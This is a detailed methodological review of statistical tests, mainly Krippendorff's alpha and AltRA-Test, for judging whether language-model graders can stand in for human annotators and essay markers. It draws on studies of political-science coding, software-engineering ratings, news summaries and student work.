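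Omar and colleagues designed the test for replacing a human, but it adapts easily to adding a grader. Adding a grader to three interchangeable humans is equivalent to replacing one of four, so k should be 4. If the humans' alpha is 0.50, the margin is 0.0375. In the earlier calculations, the grader that ranked items better than any human but was one standard deviation too lenient lowered alpha from 0.50 to 0.45, so it would fail. The grader with good correlation and half the humans' spread lowered alpha only to 0.49, so it could pass if there were enough items.

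The same margin would be about 0.04 for the ICLR conference reviews that Żurawicki and colleagues studied, given almost four reviewers per paper and an alpha of 0.34. Adding OpenReviewer lowered alpha by 0.02 on average, which is inside the margin, while adding Gemma 3 lowered it by 0.13. The study doesn't report the confidence intervals needed to tell whether OpenReviewer would have passed.

### How often the test is right

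Omar and colleagues checked their test on simulated data, where they knew the correct label for every item. Each simulated human gave the correct label most of the time and otherwise picked a label at random, weighted by how common each label was. The simulated model did the same with its own error rate. A good test should pass models that make fewer errors than the humans and fail those that make more.

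With 200 items, four possible labels and the default margin, better models passed 98 per cent of the time and worse models about 1 per cent. With 100 items, better models still passed 88 per cent of the time, so the researchers recommend using at least 100. Pass–fail marks need more items, since better models passed only 82 per cent of the time even with 200. Only one kind of worse model passed more than 5 per cent of the time. It was slightly worse than already unreliable humans and passed 8 per cent of the time.

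AltRA-Test also did better than the other two tests when Omar and colleagues ran them on the same data. For this comparison, they changed the statistical Turing test to check only for a fall. The difference was clearest when the humans tended to make the same mistake on an item and the model didn't. At their default settings, the alternative annotator test passed 18 per cent of worse models, the modified Turing test 9 per cent and AltRA-Test 2 per cent.

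These simulations included no models that were consistently lenient or harsh, or that used only the middle of the scale, although these faults matter most for scores on a scale. Leniency alone can make a good grader fail AltRA-Test, so a school should correct the grader's severity before running the test. The school should use different essays for the correction and the test, because otherwise the grader would look better than it is.

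The one check on real data used CIFAR-10H, which contains many people's labels for small photographs whose correct categories are known. The average person labels 94 per cent of them correctly. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the other 36 did. This shows that the test can distinguish good annotators from bad ones outside a simulation, although essays don't have right answers in the way these photographs do.

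### Eighteen models on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues then ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each dataset. Not every model can process every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which told the model to reason before answering, the model passed in 71 pairs (35 per cent). Counting a pair as a pass if any of up to five prompting methods succeeded raised the number to 95 (47 per cent). This second figure is somewhat too generous, because repeated attempts on the same items make it more likely that a model passes by chance. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83 pairs.

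In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the mixed panel's alpha was higher than the human panel's. In 12 it was lower, but the drop was small enough to be acceptable. In four other pairs, alpha stayed the same or rose, but the model failed because the estimate was too uncertain. A researcher who looked only at whether alpha went up or down would have misjudged these last 16 cases.

The dataset mattered more than the model. The table shows three of the datasets, all tested with the same eleven language models and the default prompt. The last column shows the alpha that random labels with the same average and spread as the humans' labels would give. With three scores per item, this is a third of the human alpha.

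| Dataset | Task | Alpha, humans only | Alpha with a model in one seat | Models that passed | Alpha with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Star rating expressed in a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 11 of 11 | 0.24 |
| Persuasion | How persuasive an argument is | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0 of 11 | 0.10 |
| Loneliness | How lonely the writer of a text is | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | 0 of 11 | 0.30 |

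Even a small model, with 3 billion parameters, raised agreement on CEBaB from 0.72 to 0.78. A grader that reported exactly the judgment the humans share would raise it to about 0.81, so a better model could add little more. The task is to work out how many stars a reviewer meant, and human readers and language models mostly agree on that.

The models did far worse on Loneliness. Three of the eleven brought alpha below 0.30, so they were worse for agreement than random labels. Weak correlation with the human scores can't explain this alone. Either these models' scores ran opposite to the humans', or the models were also much harsher, more lenient or different in how widely they spread their scores. Adding five scored examples to the plain prompt raised the mixed panel's alpha for all eleven models, which fits a difference in harshness or spread, although examples can also teach a model what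 to look for. The best result was still only 0.69, and a model had to keep alpha above 0.89 to pass.

On Persuasion, stronger models had no advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. On Persuasion, however, it lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.06, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B lowered it to 0.18. A school therefore can't infer from a model's general ability, or from its success on another task, that it will agree with the school's markers.

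The choice of test also affects the result. Omar and colleagues ran both AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test on 94 pairs of model and dataset, and the two gave the same result in 68. They passed similar numbers of pairs, 44 and 42, but not all the same ones. On EPIC, a dataset about detecting irony, AltRA-Test passed nine of eleven models and the alternative annotator test passed none. The reported winning rates imply that EPIC had about 19 annotators, so the alternative annotator test had to split the items into many small comparisons and correct for the number of comparisons, which makes it hard to pass. The humans' alpha on EPIC was also only 0.20, which makes the margin in AltRA-Test unusually wide.

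### When the humans barely agree

AltRA-Test's margin grows as human agreement falls. Omar and colleagues chose this so that the test would also work for subjective tasks, where some disagreement is unavoidable. Calderon and colleagues instead recommend a smaller margin for their own test when the humans agree poorly, because beating unreliable people proves little.

The next table shows what the default margin allows with three scores per item. The fourth column gives the lowest correlation with each human that would keep a grader within the margin, assuming its scores have the same average and spread as the humans' scores.

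| Human alpha | Margin | Lowest acceptable alpha for the mixed panel | Lowest acceptable correlation | Alpha with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.045 | −0.093 | 0.017 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.167 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.300 |

Random labels stay within the margin when human alpha is below about 0.13, regardless of panel size. The simulation results were consistent with this. A model that labelled items at random passed in 62 to 92 per cent of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, in 6 to 12 per cent when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in none when it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

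This problem occurs in practice. SOMOS is a collection of synthetic speech recordings that people rated for quality, with a human alpha of only 0.05. When Omar and colleagues compared the tests on it, all seven models passed AltRA-Test and six passed the alternative annotator test. These passes show that adding a model would not harm the panel's agreement, but that agreement was already close to zero.

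Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using their test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which keeps out random graders but not weak ones. At 0.2, a grader whose scores correlate with each human's at 0.1, half the correlation between humans, can pass if there are enough items. Calderon and colleagues' advice is safer. A researcher could follow it by setting the margin as a fixed share of the loss that random labels would cause. At a human alpha of 0.50, the default margin is 15 per cent of that loss. The same share at an alpha of 0.20 would give a margin of 0.02 instead of 0.08, although the researcher would need many more items to show that a change was that small.

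### Should a grader that raises agreement fail?

A model can fail an equivalence test because it agrees with the humans too well. On CEBaB, the default margin is 0.028 and every model raised alpha by at least 0.05, so all eleven models that passed the non-inferiority test would fail an equivalence test with the same margin.

He and colleagues want this behaviour. People disagree about films and politics for reasons, and a model that removes the disagreement isn't behaving like a person. In a study of how much opinions vary, a model that always gives the most common answer will make the public look more united than it is. Calling such a model a substitute for a human annotator would be misleading, even if each of its answers were reasonable.

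Omar and colleagues reply that most projects collect several scores to arrive at one label per item. For that purpose, the disagreement is mostly noise, and a grader that follows the common signal more closely than another human would is an improvement. In their simulations, adding an upper limit at the default margin cut the pass rate for better models from 98 per cent to 3 per cent.

An equivalence test also needs far more data. Even with a slightly wider margin (c = 0.125), simulated models with the same error rate as the humans passed only 7 per cent of the time with 100 items, 36 per cent with 200 and 52 per cent with 300. A school that tested with 100 essays would therefore nearly always reject a grader that was as good as its teachers.

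An upper limit can make an equivalence test reject the model with the best claim to represent all the raters. This happened on DICES-350, a set of conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Gemma 3 12B raised alpha from 0.20 to 0.22 and failed the statistical Turing test, which is an equivalence test, but passed when Omar and colleagues removed the upper limit. It was also the only model that passed AltRA-Test separately in every demographic group of raters.

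A non-inferiority test is the better choice for a school that averages its markers' scores. An equivalence test makes sense when the researcher wants to measure the disagreement itself, but alpha is a crude measure even of that, because two panels can have the same alpha while disagreeing about completely different items.

An upper limit also helps identify suspicious increases in alpha, whatever the scores are used for. As calculated earlier, a grader can raise the alpha of three equally strict teachers from 0.50 to at most 0.61 without copying their individual errors. If alpha rose to 0.65, the grader would most likely have seen their marks, for example because the essays and scores were in its training data.

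## How the choice of human reference affects the result

A school that runs any of these tests compares the AI grader with its own teachers, so the result might change with different teachers or with another way of using the same teachers' marks. For example, if a researcher compares the grader with the teachers' median but compares the teachers with one another, an ordinary grader can look better than a human.

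### A pooled label is easier to agree with

Averaging several teachers' marks cancels part of each teacher's error, so a grader usually agrees better with the average than with any one teacher. If m humans correlate with one another at ρ, and a grader correlates with each of them at r, its correlation with their average is

r × √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

If three teachers have ρ = 0.50 and a grader scores exactly like a fourth teacher, r is also 0.50. The grader's correlation with the teachers' average is 0.61, and a researcher who compared 0.61 with 0.50 would conclude that the grader had outperformed the teachers. A worse grader, with r = 0.41, would seem to equal them. Averaging raises the grader's correlation most when there are many humans and they agree poorly. With nine humans who correlate at 0.20, it nearly doubles the grader's correlation.

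In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured this effect on 14 political science tasks in which three people and 13 language models labelled the same texts. When they compared the models with the majority vote of the three people instead of with each person, alpha rose by 0.08 on average, even though the models' labels were the same.

There are two ways to make the comparison fair. A held-out-human baseline compares each human with a pooled target too. The researcher leaves out each rater in turn, as in the alternative annotator test, and measures how well that rater agrees with the median of the others. A pairwise comparison avoids pooling by comparing the average agreement between two humans with the average agreement between the grader and one human. The pairwise comparison is closer to what happens when a grader joins a panel, because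 the panel's alpha also depends on differences between individual raters.

The held-out baseline still favours the grader slightly, because the held-out human is compared with an average of one fewer person. In the example with three teachers, a held-out teacher correlates at 0.58 with the average of the other two, while the equally good grader correlates at 0.61 with the average of all three.

### Three software-engineering benchmarks

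He, Shan and colleagues (2026) applied both comparisons to published ratings of software in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They are a different group from the one behind the statistical Turing test. Three people had rated each of 1,163 short code summaries, and six had rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why). Nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. For each collection, the researchers used the AI grader that the original study had found best. These were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, all now old.

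Whether Mistral Large seemed to do better than a human at rating readability depended on the baseline. Its ratings had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median, which was higher than the students' alpha with one another (0.23) but lower than a held-out student's alpha with the median of the other eight (0.40). In the pairwise comparison, alpha averaged 0.18 between two students and 0.11 between the model and a student.

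The next table gives the pairwise results for all nine comparisons.

| Material and quality rated | Two humans | AI grader and a human | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.21) |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
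| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.27) |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.17 (0.12 to 0.23) |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| Java code, readability | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.16) |

Human pairs agreed more than grader–human pairs in all nine comparisons, and the interval for the difference includes zero only for readability. The original studies chose these graders because they matched the same human ratings best, which should, if anything, overstate their agreement with humans.

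The effect on a panel's reliability would vary a good deal. Adding GPT-4-turbo to the three raters of Java summaries would lower the average pairwise alpha for fluency from 0.49 to 0.34. Adding GPT-4 to the six raters of commit messages would lower the average for the "why" ratings only from 0.69 to 0.68.

### Why disputed items flatter the grader

He, Shan and colleagues also sorted the items by how well the human raters agreed on them. On 68 Python summaries, all three raters gave different scores for content. GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 with the median score on these summaries, while the held-out humans had −0.02. On 23 such Java summaries, the values were 0.45 and 0.02. It looks as if the model judges hard cases better than people do, but the way the researchers picked the items can produce this result by itself:

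1. Teachers A, B and C are equally good, and each marks essays as pass or fail.
2. A researcher picks out the essays on which A and B disagree. A and B agree on none of these essays, however well they agree in general.
3. C's marks had no part in the choice. Since there are only two possible marks, C always agrees with either A or B, and matches each of them about half the time.
4. C therefore seems to agree with A and B far better than they agree with each other, although C is no better a marker than they are.

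An AI grader in C's place would have the same advantage. So would a coin, which would also match each teacher half the time.

To check for this effect in the code summaries, He, Shan and colleagues put one human rater in the model's place and called a summary disputed if the other two raters disagreed about it. On the disputed summaries, the held-out rater had a lead in alpha of 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's lead was only 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python. The model's lead on disputed summaries is therefore no evidence that it judges them better than a person would.

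For the commit messages, most of GPT-4's apparent lead over the human raters comes from comparing it with their median rating. On the 200 messages whose "why" ratings differed most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with one another. A held-out rater reached 0.57 with the median of the others, and the remaining difference wasn't significant. A stricter check used five raters' scores both to sort the messages and to compute the median, then compared GPT-4 and the sixth rater with that median. The sixth rater was ahead by 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.12.

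Sorting items by human agreement has the opposite effect on items where everyone agrees. Human alpha on those items is 1.00 because they were chosen for unanimity, so a grader that differs from the humans even once scores lower. When the held-out rater no longer helped to choose the "unanimous" commit messages, human alpha on them dropped from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 still did significantly worse. But Mistral Large's deficit on the readability ratings with the most agreement fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

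The same problem affects Human-Ceiling Agreement, a summary score that He, Shan and colleagues propose. A grader gets 0 if it scores at random, and 1 if its scores are as close to the humans' scores as the humans' scores are to one another. The measure gives more weight to items on which the humans agree much better than random scorers would. Disputed items make up half of the "why" ratings but get only 17 per cent of the weight.

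This weighting favours the humans because it gives most weight to items on which they happened to agree. Suppose three teachers each mark essays correctly 80 per cent of the time, and half the essays deserve to pass. Only unanimous essays get any weight, so the teachers' measured disagreement is zero. A fourth, equally accurate teacher would disagree with them on 21 per cent of these essays and score 0.58. GPT-4's 0.87 on the "why" ratings therefore doesn't show that it does worse than another human would. The pairwise comparison over all items is better evidence because it involves neither pooling nor selection.

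### Newer models on the same benchmarks

Replacing these old graders with newer models did not consistently improve agreement. He, Shan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all three collections. Opus agreed with the pooled label better than the original grader did in four of the nine comparisons, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 each did so in two. In all nine, all three models agreed with the pooled label significantly less than the held-out human did.

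The newer models all did better than GPT-4 at rating how well a commit message describes a change. They did much worse than GPT-4-turbo at rating the conciseness of Java summaries. GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.45 on that task, compared with 0.24 for Gemini, 0.15 for Opus and −0.01 for GPT-5.5.

Values that low may partly reflect severity, which often changes from one model to the next. The comparison also favours the older models, because the researchers reused prompts that the original studies had selected with those models. A school therefore can't count on a newer model to agree better with its teachers under an old prompt, though we can't tell from this comparison how well the newer models would do with their own prompts and a correction for severity.

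Two systems that combine several AI ratings, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, brought no consistent gain either. Both matched the held-out student on readability but fell well short of the student on most other ratings.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Even a fair comparison depends on who the humans are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 machine-written news summaries from SummEval. Two separate panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, score them too, and correlated its scores with each panel's average.

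| Quality | AI grader and experts | AI grader and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Factual consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This model looks like a fairly good grader when compared with the experts but a useless one when compared with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't scoring at random, but the experts predicted their scores no better than the model did. As the model's size rose from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts increased from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

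Adding the grader would also change the two panels' alphas by different amounts. For coherence, the experts' alpha is 0.55 and the crowdworkers' is 0.50. If the grader's scores had the same average and spread as each panel's, adding it would lower the experts' alpha to about 0.52 and the crowdworkers' to about 0.34. Adding a typical expert to the crowdworkers would lower their alpha about as much.

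Both panels' averages are reliable by the usual estimate (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers on coherence), so reliability doesn't show which panel to trust. The experts' scores are more useful for choosing the best of the 16 computer systems that wrote the summaries, and SummEval exists to compare those systems. Which system wrote a summary explained 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1 per cent of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on which news article the summary was about. These results don't prove that the experts were right about each summary.

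The cause of the split is unknown. The experts scored in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71 in SummEval's original report. The crowdworkers scored once, separately, and reached 0.49, which is higher than the experts' alpha in the first round.

An error in the data could also produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the scores would still agree with one another and vary by article, but they would hardly correlate with anyone else's. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing the published alphas, but that can't detect this error, because alpha doesn't depend on which summary a set of scores belongs to.

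### When a panel holds two views

The result can also depend on which raters within a panel serve as the reference. The 123 safety raters in DICES-350 belong to 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. When Omar and colleagues applied AltRA-Test, four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and two other groups.

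Omar and colleagues conclude that the pooled test had averaged out a misalignment with one group. That may be right, but all the failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests has many chances to fail one by bad luck. The standard also differed between groups. Latinx raters had the highest alpha among themselves, 0.25, and White raters the lowest, 0.14. With the default margin, a model whose scores have the same mean and spread as the raters' needs a correlation of at least 0.14 with each Latinx rater but only 0.01 with each White rater. A model that agreed equally well with both groups could therefore pass with White raters and fail with Latinx raters. This can't fully explain the failures, because the standard was almost as high for Black raters, whose alpha was 0.24, and Gemini and Terra passed with them.

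When a panel has two legitimate views, alpha may fall only because the AI grader scores by the less common one. Suppose four of five teachers mainly reward argument and the fifth mainly rewards style. Scores from two teachers with the same priority correlate at 0.60, and scores from two with different priorities correlate at 0.20, so alpha for the panel is 0.44. The table shows what happens when the panel adds an AI grader whose scores have the same average and spread as the teachers' scores.

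| AI grader added to the five teachers | Alpha |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Scores like another teacher who rewards argument | 0.47 |
| Measures argument without error | 0.52 |
| Scores like another teacher who rewards style | 0.39 |
| Measures style without error | 0.41 |
| Gives equal weight to both, without error | 0.50 |

Adding even a perfect judge of style lowers alpha, while adding an ordinary judge of argument raises it. Similarly, in simulations by Omar and colleagues, a grader that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel, even if it made fewer errors than the humans. A grader that ignored the smaller group usually passed.

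If the school values both argument and style, it must decide how much each should count before it can interpret the change in alpha. It could then compute agreement separately for the teachers who favor argument and those who favor style, if it knows who they are and has enough of them. The scores alone may not identify the two groups, because a consistent minority view and random error can both make a teacher's marks differ from the rest.

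Treating a model's disagreement with the panel as a minority view also requires evidence that some people hold that view. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) had three small models label social media posts as hate speech or not. Because people can legitimately disagree about hate speech, the researchers also used cross-rater reliability, a measure for subjective tasks that compares two groups of raters. The models still diverged from the humans. Each human's kappa with the other humans' consensus was between 0.46 and 0.85. The best model's kappa with the human majority was at most 0.34, and the other two models stayed near zero. The models had no definition of hate speech to work from, so better instructions might have helped, but nothing in these results suggests that they shared the view of an overlooked group of raters.

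### Fourteen studies where models matched the humans

The software results suggest that a model usually agrees less with people than people do with one another, but Nakamura and colleagues found something different. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and turned each study's description of its labels into a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling. The three researchers and 13 models then independently gave each text a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contained moral rhetoric. The next table divides the studies by how well the three researchers agreed with one another.

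| Studies | Alpha, two humans | Alpha, a model and a human | Model matches a held-out human when the other two agree | When the other two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 | 89% | 66% |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 81% | 65% |

The alphas leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. The percentages avoid the selection effect described above, because neither the model nor the held-out human helped to sort the texts. The texts that divided the models more also divided people more, which suggests that the texts or the rules were often unclear. On 20 texts from each of two studies, two political scientists with expertise in the subject agreed 93 per cent of the time where the models were most united, but only 60 per cent where they were most divided.

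Nakamura and colleagues' claim that the models and humans are "observationally equivalent" is stronger than the results allow, because it rests on a comparison of averages rather than an equivalence test with a margin. In the seven studies with higher agreement, adding a model to the three coders would change the average pairwise alpha from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.63, depending on the model, and a school would probably care about that difference between models. In the other seven, alpha would rise from 0.28 to between 0.29 and 0.36.

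These results look better for the models than the software results do, probably in part because the tasks differ. A yes-or-no label under written rules leaves less room for differences in severity and spread than a quality rating from 1 to 5. In the political-science studies, the models and the people also worked from the same codebook. Pooling can't explain the difference, because both sets of figures compare individuals with individuals.

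The three coders were doctoral students who had no training for these tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team might have agreed better and been harder for a model to match. In the one study where the researchers rewrote the codebook to make the rules clearer, alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. A model that seemed as good as a human under the vague rules could therefore fall behind once the humans had clearer ones.

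But poor human agreement is only part of the explanation. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), two humans had an average kappa of 0.80 on 1,994 items, and GPT-4.5 reached 0.81. Nakamura and colleagues repeated their comparison on tasks for which they had the original coders' labels and detailed instructions. On one task, about nostalgia in political language, the four original coders had an average alpha of 0.56 with one another, and GPT-5.5 had 0.54 with them.

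Another of these tasks was to sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels more closely (alphas of 0.64 and 0.67) than the three doctoral students did (an average of 0.46), although the students were attentive and had the same codebook. The students and the models were compared with the same label for each report, so pooling gave neither side an advantage.

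## AI graders beside human markers of student work

Teachers usually mark with a rubric with several criteria, so an AI grader can agree with them on one criterion and not on another. The most detailed study of this is by Baumartz and colleagues, who used 631 responses from an assessment in which German students searched the web and then wrote a short text. Economics students argued for and against a proposal, such as using personalised nudges to save energy. Medical students worked through a case, such as an ear infection in a toddler. The researchers replaced each human marker in turn with each AI grader (a model combined with a particular prompt) and recomputed alpha.

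The best replacement kept or raised alpha on 91 of the 103 criteria. The table groups the criteria by what they assess and gives the average alpha for each group.

| What the marker decides | Criteria | Alpha, humans only | Alpha, best replacement | Criteria where alpha fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: does the response give a certain diagnosis, symptom, test or treatment? (yes/no) | 60 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 3 |
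| Economics: does it address the problem, reach a clear conclusion, argue soundly, cover both sides? (yes/no) | 15 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Economics: how many arguments does it contain? (0 to 4) | 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| How coherent is it? (0 to 3) | 8 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Overall score, calculated from the other criteria | 8 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Did the student make a serious attempt? (yes/no) | 8 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 6 |

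Half of the falls in alpha come from the question about a serious attempt. The human markers answered yes 94 per cent of the time, and on seven of the eight tasks the AI graders always answered yes. Replacing one of four humans with a grader that always gives the same answer should reduce alpha to about two-thirds of its original value. On a task about relocating a startup, which had four markers, alpha fell from 0.82 to 0.55, as this predicts. A language model can still handle the question, though. On the nudging task, where the researchers tried extra prompts, one of those prompts raised alpha from 0.68 to 0.83.

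Five of the other six falls were no larger than 0.023. In the sixth, a single mark took alpha from 1 to 0. All three humans had given every response the same mark on that criterion, and alpha is exactly zero when one mark out of more than 150 differs from all the others. On another criterion of the same task, one human had given two stray marks, which held alpha at −0.006, and replacing that person raised it to 1.000. Counting the criteria on which alpha rose or fell gives these two cases the same weight as any others.

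### Facts and judgements

The AI graders did best on the criteria where the humans did best. Alpha among the humans averaged 0.57 on the medical yes/no criteria and 0.43 on coherence, and the best replacement raised both by a similar amount. Having something concrete to look for seems to help markers agree, while a yes/no format alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Markers agreed well on whether a medical response listed particular emergency measures (0.68 to 0.97) but poorly on whether an economics response argued coherently (0.17 to 0.36), although both are yes/no questions. Emirtekin and Özarslan, whom Baumartz and colleagues cite, similarly found that models agreed with humans more on facts and definitions in short answers than on criteria that required inference.

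In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) used one fixed AI grader, so their results don't depend on choosing the best of many. Two instructors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, now an old model, scored 930 written responses from three university courses on five criteria. The researchers compared the model with the average of the two instructors, which makes its correlation look higher than it would with one instructor. The last column of the table corrects for this by estimating the model's correlation with a single instructor, assuming that the two instructors' scores were equally spread out.

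| Criterion | Two instructors (ICC) | Model and instructors' average (ICC) | Model and one instructor (estimated correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Logical flow | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Originality | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Quality | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The model's scores agreed with an instructor's more closely than the instructors' scores agreed with each other on specificity and accuracy, and slightly less closely on logical flow and originality. On quality, the instructors' scores were unrelated to each other, but the model's scores were somewhat related to theirs. Perhaps each instructor rewarded something different and the model's scores reflected a little of both. Adding the model would raise agreement on quality from about zero to roughly 0.24, but it would be unclear what the panel was agreeing about.

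On the total score, the two instructors had an ICC of 0.82 with each other, while the model had an ICC of 0.70 with one and 0.77 with the other. Adding the model to the panel would lower the average pairwise ICC from 0.82 to 0.76.

AI and human graders can agree poorly on every criterion when all the criteria call for judgement. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models score 67 Italian psychology essays for pertinence, coherence, originality and feasibility. Agreement with the human scores was consistently low. Overall marks can also hide disagreement, as in an experiment described by Cardiff University. The models' overall marks were fairly close to the human ones, but their marks on individual criteria and essays were not, and the gap on one essay was 40 marks.

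### The best of two hundred tries

The 91 successes in the German study are hard to interpret because Baumartz and colleagues tried many combinations. For each criterion, they tested about 200 ways of replacing a human marker with an AI grader, and counted a success if any of them kept alpha from falling. Only 14.6 per cent of the replacements kept it from falling, whereas another human as good as the existing markers would do so about half the time.

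Choosing the best of many test results favours graders that were lucky in the essays they were tested on. Suppose a grader really lowers alpha by 0.05, and the choice of essays gives the measured change a standard error of 0.05. A single test will show no fall in alpha 16 per cent of the time. If a school tests ten such graders independently and keeps the one with the best result, that grader's test will show no fall 82 per cent of the time.

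The 200 pairings for each criterion are far from independent, because they share models, prompts and human marks. But even 14 independent pairings, each with a 14.6 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success on 89 per cent of criteria, about the proportion in the study.

Chance can't explain all of the results. When graders judged whether responses about a wind park addressed the problem, alpha rose from 0.23 to 0.78, too large a change to be noise in 86 responses. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters also gave the best result far more often than any other model, although it ran in more configurations than most.

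Baumartz and colleagues call their figures best-case results and advise schools to validate a grader on each task and criterion. However, they selected the best graders on the same responses they used to measure agreement, so any luck in the selection inflates their figures. Selecting graders on half of the responses and measuring agreement on the other half would have removed this effect. A school would also have to make this choice many times, because the ten best configurations for one criterion included, on average, only about five of the ten best for another.

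The researchers also tried replacing two humans with AI graders, which raised the number of successful criteria in the main experiment from 89 to 93. The increase could come from the AI graders agreeing with each other, so it isn't necessarily stronger evidence for them. A panel of three then has only one human, and one of its three pairs consists of two AI graders. If these correlate at 0.9 with each other and at only 0.4 with the human, the average over the three pairs is 0.57. That is higher than for three humans who correlate at 0.50, even though each AI grader agrees with the remaining human less than another human would.

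### When the outlier is a person

The best result for a criterion also depends on which human the AI replaces. Alpha among the humans was only 0.04 for whether responses to the nudging task reached a clear conclusion, mostly because of one marker, rater B. The best replacement raised alpha to 0.47, but removing rater B without adding an AI grader would probably have produced some of that gain.

The Thai bar-exam study *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* reports every score that three examiners and three leading models gave to 15 answers, so we can calculate alpha for any panel of these graders and separate the two effects.

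| Panel | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Examiners A, B and C | 0.36 |
| A, B and C, plus Claude | 0.44 |
| B and C | 0.76 |
| B and C, plus Claude | 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.22 |
| A and C, plus Claude | 0.39 |

Replacing examiner A with Claude raised alpha only because it removed A. Adding Claude to the two remaining examiners slightly lowered the panel's agreement. Replacing B with Claude instead hardly changed alpha (0.39).

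Most of the disagreement among the examiners concerns three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The official marking rules don't specify whether such reasoning counts as "unusable", worth 0 or 1, or "good", worth 7 or 8. Examiner A gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, alpha among the examiners is 0.73. Of 26 models that scored the same answers, 22 were close to B and C, and none consistently scored like A. Replacing A with almost any of them would therefore have raised alpha by removing A's stricter but defensible reading of the rules.

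### Generous marks and narrow ranges

In the Greek study *Can AI Grade Like a Human?* (Zacharis and Papadakis, 2025), two lecturers and an AI system marked 91 essays from teacher-education courses using a common rubric. The lecturers agreed unusually well with each other, with an ICC of 0.88, but the AI system's ICC was only 0.41 with one lecturer and 0.28 with the other. Adding the AI system to the panel would lower the average pairwise ICC from 0.88 to 0.52.

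The system gave marks 2.71 points higher than one lecturer and 3.32 points higher than the other, and it used a narrower range. These differences lower the absolute-agreement ICC, which Zacharis and Papadakis used, so the low ICC values don't show that the system ranked the essays badly.

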